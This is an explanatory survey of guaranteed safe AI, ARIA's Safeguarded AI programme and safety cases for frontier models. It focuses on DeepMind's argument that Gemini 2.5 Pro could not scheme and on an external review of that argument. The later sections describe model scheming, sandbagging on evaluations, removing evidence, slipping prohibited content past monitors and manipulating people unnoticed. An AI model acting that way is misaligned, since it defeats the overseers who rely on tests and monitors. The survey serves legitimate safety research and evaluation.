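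The last objection is that competition will lead companies to keep using neural networks for the tasks machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified code will match their performance on those tasks. He also doubts that developers can stay safe by building only tools that give advice. Anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out the answer.

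Dalrymple and colleagues answer the cost objection by arguing that a specification and a world model can serve many AI systems, whereas a full set of tests has to be rerun for each new one. This is plausible for a power grid, whose physics stays the same from year to year, but less so for a general-purpose assistant, because the world model would have to cover the new ways each new ability lets the assistant affect the world.

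### What "guarantee" means

Dickson disputed the belief that proofs could guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world, but did not object to using formal models for rough estimates of failure rates. Ammann called this a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates.

A proof can establish that two machines will never run at the same time, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1 percent. Ammann's third kind of proof is weaker because it shows only that an estimate of the risk would become correct if the computer ran long enough. Today's estimate may be missing an important case.

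Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of a "guaranteed solution to the control problem", but not Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition accepts all three kinds. Most people would not call the third kind a guarantee. A passenger who hears that an aircraft's risk estimate will eventually be right has learned very little about today's flight. The broader definition makes the proposal more achievable, partly because a weaker assurance can satisfy it. Buyers need to know which kind they are being offered, as VIPER's customers did.

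Dickson also expected any guarantees to last for only a short time. Ammann accepts that nobody knows how far ahead a verifier could check, but thinks short guarantees would still be useful if the system needed a new one before it could continue. The grid planner works this way, half an hour at a time. This approach would be much harder to apply to an AI system that designs a drug or advises on economic policy, because the effects may take years to appear.

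### How strong the adversaries will be

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what kind of attacker people expect. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that hostile AI systems will be at least as good as the best human hackers, and will probably find any weakness that a proof has not ruled out. On that assumption, testing is close to worthless, and a proof is worth producing even if it takes enormous resources. Someone who expects weaker attackers, or more time to respond to them, has good reason to prefer methods that take fewer resources.

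A stronger attacker also makes the gaps in a proof more dangerous. An AI system able to find any bug in a program could look just as hard for something the world model left out. Ammann lists the criticism that a highly intelligent system might hide harmful effects in a plan that passes verification. The case for proof therefore gets stronger as attackers improve, but only for properties whose assumptions are very secure, such as those of a lock or a cryptographic program.

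In his replies to Dickson's readers, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks through software without security holes, hardware that does not leak secrets, and controls on the chips that AI runs on. Readers objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem, and thought the period before all AI ran on proven infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

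Protecting a system is also much easier to specify than making it harmless. A program can carry a proof that outsiders cannot take it over. But proving that it will never damage anyone else's computer would require a model of every machine it could reach, because an ordinary-looking series of requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in a distant database.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. ARIA published David Dalrymple's plan for the programme in early 2024. Work began in the middle of that year and is due to end in late 2027.

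The original plan had three parts. The first was to build the mathematical languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The second was to train AI systems to use them, and the third was to apply the results in areas such as energy, where failures have serious consequences. A "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world would allow only actions that came with a suitable guarantee. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

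In 2025 ARIA cancelled the main part of the AI training work, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and that many of the abilities the programme meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's technology chief asked why they did not just stop.

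Dalrymple also widened the programme's scope, which had mainly been controlling physical systems, to include software, computer hardware and the oversight of AI agents doing research. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet rather than dedicated wires. The HACMS project had already shown that verified software could withstand determined attackers, and he hoped that AI would make such work faster and cheaper. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), a newsletter that follows guaranteed safe AI, turned more explicitly towards security at about the same time.

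Ammann, who had taken over as director by May 2026, set out the programme's second thesis that month in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million once meant for training AI systems had gone to the tools instead. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The new tools are for many AI agents working at once. The researchers want a common mathematical language that can combine, for example, the equations of a generator with the logic of its software and the random behaviour of the weather. They also want a database that accepts a new statement only when its proof has been verified. Other teams are working on ways for people to examine specifications, and on how to decide whose views about acceptable risk a specification should reflect.

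Cybersecurity is the first application. Grid balancing is still planned for later, along with supply chains and clinical trial design. Ammann doubts that anyone could write a conventional proof of stability for a grid run by a neural network. She prefers learned certificates, such as the neural Lyapunov functions that control theorists already train.

### Which predictions came true

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI were right that AI would help write proofs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make formal verification fast and cheap. The best systems they could cite at the time proved 82.6 percent of a set of known theorems. Anthropic has since used Claude to prove security properties of 123 software libraries, so a shortage of people to write proofs is no longer a good reason to dismiss guaranteed safe AI.

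That result does not refute Hatfield-Dodds, who supported using AI to write verified software. He objected that some people offered it as a substitute for other AI safety work, and the proofs do not show how Claude itself will behave. Ammann's thesis lists a related question as unresolved. How much the programme can gain from AI agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and she is unsure whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

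No one has properly tested Dickson's objections about the physical world. ARIA now starts with software, where the world model describes a processor and an operating system, and the specification can be as short as "no one gets in without a password". The reasons ARIA gave for the change were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better security, so it was not a concession to Dickson, but it postpones the harder question of whether the objections hold.

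The political part of the plan has done worst. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme needs a worldwide standard that prevents powerful chips from running unproved code, and ARIA no longer counts on agreement even about gatekeepers. Better theorem provers alone will not change that, but a working demonstration might. A power grid would be a good place for one because its operators could count how often the monitor detected events that the model had ruled out.

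## Safety cases for frontier AI models since 2024

Since 2024, some AI companies have planned to use safety cases to justify their decisions about whether to release new models. A safety case can combine test results, expert judgment and proofs in one argument. Companies make these decisions every few months, although nobody can yet write a world model that covers everything a general-purpose chatbot might affect.

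### A format from nuclear plants and oil platforms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case to 1965, when Britain introduced it for the nuclear industry. Regulators had usually told companies which design rules to follow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking whether its own plant was safe. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Britain required offshore platform operators to submit safety cases too.

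Buhl and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought safety cases suited frontier models for similar reasons. Nobody knows which rules would make such a model safe, any rules would soon be out of date, and developers know far more about their models than regulators do. In a safety case, the developer chooses the methods and has to convince a reviewer that they were enough. However, reviewers have to use their judgment, so they may be inconsistent or too friendly to the industry.

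Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies that set the ability thresholds at which stronger safeguards would be required. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. A company can follow its framework perfectly and still have set its thresholds in the wrong place, so Buhl and colleagues wanted a safety case to justify the thresholds as well.

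### No fixed use and no failure record

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use for almost anything. A factory robot behind a light curtain, by contrast, has one job and one obvious way to hurt people. Their example objective was to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10⁻⁷ a year. By the formula for failure-free testing, showing this from experience would take 30 million years of use without such an event.

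Aviation regulators don't confirm their failure-rate targets by testing, but aircraft engineers have failure rates for parts and decades of accident reports. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that alignment researchers have no such base rates and no well-defined list of the ways a system can fail, and that the systems keep changing. A company can still use a target like 10⁻⁷ to express how careful it means to be, but nobody can calculate whether a model meets it.

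Buhl and colleagues' sketch relies on an inability argument. The developer lists the abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, experts set a red line for each, and testers show that the model falls short of it, with a margin to allow for a year of improvements in prompting and tools. This argument requires no accident statistics, but it no longer holds once a model crosses a red line. The developer must then argue that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably.

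Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for finished models, arguing that a model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training and continue until the company retires the model, with a log of every hazard and what the company did about it.

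Critics also question the practice of counting only potential catastrophes as hazards. They suggest that if training gives a model the wrong goal, this is a hazard even when it could not cause billions of dollars of damage. A safety engineer would log the fault first and then estimate how much harm it could do.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on extreme risks. Engineers usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, and the paper notes that even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the result practically infinite. It suggests using Britain's principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost is too high, so the principle would forbid releasing the model at all.

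### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which presented a safety case about scheming (pursuing hidden aims while evading detection) and applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure of the safety case before criticising it, and this account follows that description.

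DeepMind's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in use inside the company, even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developers did not intend. This let DeepMind avoid the much harder task of showing that Gemini's aims were good. The argument had two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
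- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings, such as how its developers run and monitor it. DeepMind defended the stealth requirement by comparing the model with an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as they are.

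DeepMind supported the second premise with 16 tests, 11 of which concerned situational awareness. In nine of these 11, the model could finish its task only if it noticed that it first had to change a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

The five stealth tests were more varied. One required the model to do something forbidden and then remove the evidence. Another required it to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. The others tested whether it could break rules profitably over a long task, exploit a pattern in its oversight, or steer a person towards a bad decision unnoticed. DeepMind compared some of the results with those of a few human testers.

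If the tests measured the right abilities and Gemini did badly on them, then it lacked those abilities and, by the first premise, could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind expected this conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months.

Requiring two abilities seems to provide extra safety because both sets of tests would have to be wrong, but it helps much less if the errors have a common cause, as with redundant flight software. A model could fail both sets at once by deliberately doing badly, which is known as sandbagging.

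### Six reviewers and twenty objections

The six reviewers had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

The reviewers of DeepMind's paper used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. Its users break an argument into claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them, then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a particular step. Each reviewer first read the paper alone to avoid being influenced by the others' doubts. Together they then modelled the system, worked out how it might cause harm, weighed the evidence and built arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. They tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy,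 to counteract the tendency of a safety case's writers to look for support for their own conclusion.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list 20 defeaters for DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including the possibility of sandbagging, but had not shown why the case held despite them.

Some objections concerned missing definitions. DeepMind did not say how much harm counted as "severe", so the reviewers set their own threshold of roughly a billion dollars, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has 185,000 employees and makes phone software used by billions of people. A safety engineer would demand much stronger evidence for deployment across Google.

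The reviewers also rejected the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Ordinary checks have failed to stop harmful code that nobody tried to hide. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

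These examples show that oversight can miss a very harmful change, and a scheming model might pass off sabotage as a mistake. But both were accidents, while most of DeepMind's paper is about deliberate concealment, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold. Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a better example. In 2008, the French bank lost almost €5 billion on enormous unauthorised bets that one of its traders had hidden from its controls.

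The objections to the tests are stronger. The reviewers counted the eleven awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them required much the same thing. Of the five stealth tests, they thought only two, removing evidence and evading the monitor, were useful evidence for DeepMind's claim. The test of steering people's decisions was slight evidence against that claim, since models swayed people undetected in 35 to 56 percent of cases.

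The reviewers judged such evidence by asking how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95 percent of the time and a model with it fails 20 percent of the time. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a failure should be about 83 percent sure that the ability is absent. But if a capable model has a 50 percent chance of failing on purpose, its failure rate rises to 60 percent, and the same person should be only about 61 percent sure.

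The reviewers gave no probabilities of their own, because these would have been too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

DeepMind tested the model mostly in isolation. The reviewers described a deployed system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people in charge, and considered that DeepMind had tested only one. A model that cannot work out how the network of the organisation using it is arranged might find a description in its instructions. Memory could also let it build up knowledge over many sessions, which a single-session test would miss.

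The reviewers recommend that companies state which decision a safety case supports, describe the whole system and its surroundings, keep a hazard log, and say what would make the case expire. They also ask companies to describe their tests, including any precautions against sandbagging, and to give trusted outsiders access to evidence too sensitive to publish. They advise companies to sign the case as an organisation, so that criticism does not fall on individual employees.

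The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. Some of their complaints, such as the missing hazard log, would be harsh for a research paper, but the problems with the tests would matter either way. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, which made most of their review possible.

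### A robot maker and its coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) examines what happens when another company wants to build on an AI developer's safety case. Its example is RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The researchers played the roles of people at the company and considered the risk that the agent might scheme. They treated DeepMind's safety case as a component, much as a carmaker might use a supplier's evidence about its brakes.

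DeepMind's safety case depended on oversight inside DeepMind, so the team could not reuse it unchanged. They replaced that assumption with an argument about how RobotCorp would check the agent's code. This raised timing problems that DeepMind's case had not covered. RobotCorp might detect a scheming agent and shut it down, but code the agent had already written could still be running in robots on factory floors. The agent might also become more capable during the period the safety case was supposed to cover.

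The trial was mainly meant to try out a method for checking whether the person who approves a system understands the safety argument for it. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now write a coherent-looking safety case that nobody understands, which updates an older complaint about program proofs that nobody reads. A proof checker can make an unread proof trustworthy, but no equivalent program can check whether a safety case omits an important hazard. Their method requires decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they do not understand. The team devised tests of these abilities but did not try them on anyone.

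They concluded that a real RobotCorp would benefit from component safety cases, but that developers of frontier models do not make them available.

### Reviews by outsiders

A few reviews have been published. The closest that the April reviewers knew of were by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, and in March 2026 it reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the first review on its website. Unlike the DeepMind reviewers, METR worked closely with the developer.

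As of August 2026, outside review had begun, but customers could not expect to find it for any given model. Reviewers who work with a company can ask for missing evidence but depend on its cooperation, whereas the DeepMind reviewers were free to criticise but had to guess at much of the system they were judging.

### A code for alignment research

The tests in a safety case usually come from research papers, so Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposes stricter rules for the research, in a code of eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans, code and data, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. At least one independent team would try to refute any major safety claim. Researchers would also preserve data and models for later use, test systems against attack, and keep a register of what remains uncertain.

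Under Navaie's proposal, the requirements depend on how people will use the result. Someone exploring an idea would mainly have to label speculation as such, while a claim used to justify deploying a model would have to meet all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous or confidential material, but a committee would have to sign a public record of the reasons. Navaie intends the proposal to make safety claims possible to check, not to certify that any system is safe.

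The code still needs work. One table lists the eighth principle as "epistemic hygiene", which mostly means separating speculation from fact, while another lists it as "decision relevance", which means telling decision-makers what a result does and does not imply.

In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice.

| What the paper contained | Papers | 95% interval |
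|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Adequate disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| A substantial discussion of limitations | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

None of the ten alignment papers cited a replication, audit or attack by an outside team that tested its central claim. Navaie argues that such citations therefore cannot be common. But even if the ten papers were a fair sample, finding none is consistent with more than a quarter of all alignment papers citing independent verification. Navaie also coded all the papers alone, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. A study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

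A bigger problem is that a paper cannot cite replications done after its publication. Navaie's separate audit of eight well-known papers, for example, counted only evidence in each paper and in material its authors had linked. It gave Madry and colleagues' 2018 paper on adversarial training one point out of two for verification, even though that defence had survived Athalye and colleagues' attacks the same year. A better study would also search for later papers that tested the original claim.

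The audit's published scores for independent verification do not match Navaie's statement that it scored near zero in every group of papers. Papers on learning from human feedback averaged 0.75 out of 2, and the single papers on interpretability (how networks work internally) and robustness each scored 1. Only the two papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) scored zero. Uncertainty registers and full reporting scored zero in every group. A second coder scored three of the eight papers and agreed with about 83 percent of the original scores.

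Research on adversarial examples supports the recommendation of independent verification much better than the pilot does. In that research, outsiders broke at least 20 published defences that their designers and referees had accepted.

### How the field decides what to believe

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues in the journal *First Monday*, helps explain why formal checks are uncommon. It describes how the AI safety community grew out of effective altruism (a movement to do good as effectively as possible) and concern about human extinction. Ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Navaie, the study found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that its small size and shared assumptions could create blind spots.

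Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own institutions outside academia, leaving behind some of its problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Readers of an open forum can expose a bad argument within hours, much faster than a journal can, but none of them is obliged to rerun an experiment, and most could not afford to.

Researchers also disagree about which experiments are worth running. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about studies with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Every group wanted more of this research than it was doing. But technical researchers preferred it to automated methods less strongly than researchers who study AI's social effects did, and they collaborated less often with other disciplines.

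This is partly for practical reasons. One interviewee had designed a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, then lost the grant. Another estimated that a typical computational paper cost under $1,000. Others had advisers who opposed work with human subjects. Some technical researchers also doubted interviews and other qualitative evidence, which one thought was easier to manipulate than numbers.

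The survey probably overstates support for human research, because Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one interdisciplinary conference and the people who agreed to interviews were likely already interested in such work. Still, the finding is directly relevant to DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind assumed that human overseers would stop any model without exceptional stealth. The reviewers asked for evidence of how well overseers perform when tired, rushed or facing a persuasive model, and only experiments with people can supply that evidence.

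### Whether to import engineering standards

The most practical objection is that review is slow. The DeepMind review took three months, most of the period for which DeepMind expected its case to hold, and it appeared almost a year after the case. Under Navaie's code, a company that submitted its claims to hostile replication would also fall behind competitors that did not. Navaie suggests that conferences, funders and regulators apply the same requirements to everyone, and that funders spend 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets on trying to refute important claims.

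Another objection is that engineering standards rely on statistics that AI developers lack. Without these statistics, a company can complete every part of a risk assessment and still be guessing how large the risks are. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods may not transfer to AI. In their example on chemical and biological weapons, they list several kinds of training that would reduce the danger but do not say how much would remain.

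Writing a safety case can also become a substitute for making a system safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. An AI company that wants to release a model has an even stronger reason to assume from the start that the model is safe.

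Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. But that describes how safety cases should work, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well they do, although most practitioners consider them effective. By the standards of Navaie's code, the claim that safety cases improve safety would need independent testing.

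The best argument for safety cases is that they let outsiders find errors in a developer's reasoning. DeepMind wrote down why it believed that a model that fails to edit a configuration file cannot do severe harm, so six outsiders working part-time could find the steps that did not hold. A table of low test scores would have looked reassuring without requiring DeepMind to explain its reasoning.

The reviewers' experience also partly answers the objection about speed. Many of the faults were obvious to at least one reviewer on first reading, and with closer contact the reviewers could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing. A company could get much of that benefit by having critical readers spend a few days looking for faults before a release, provided it was willing to delay the release if they found any.
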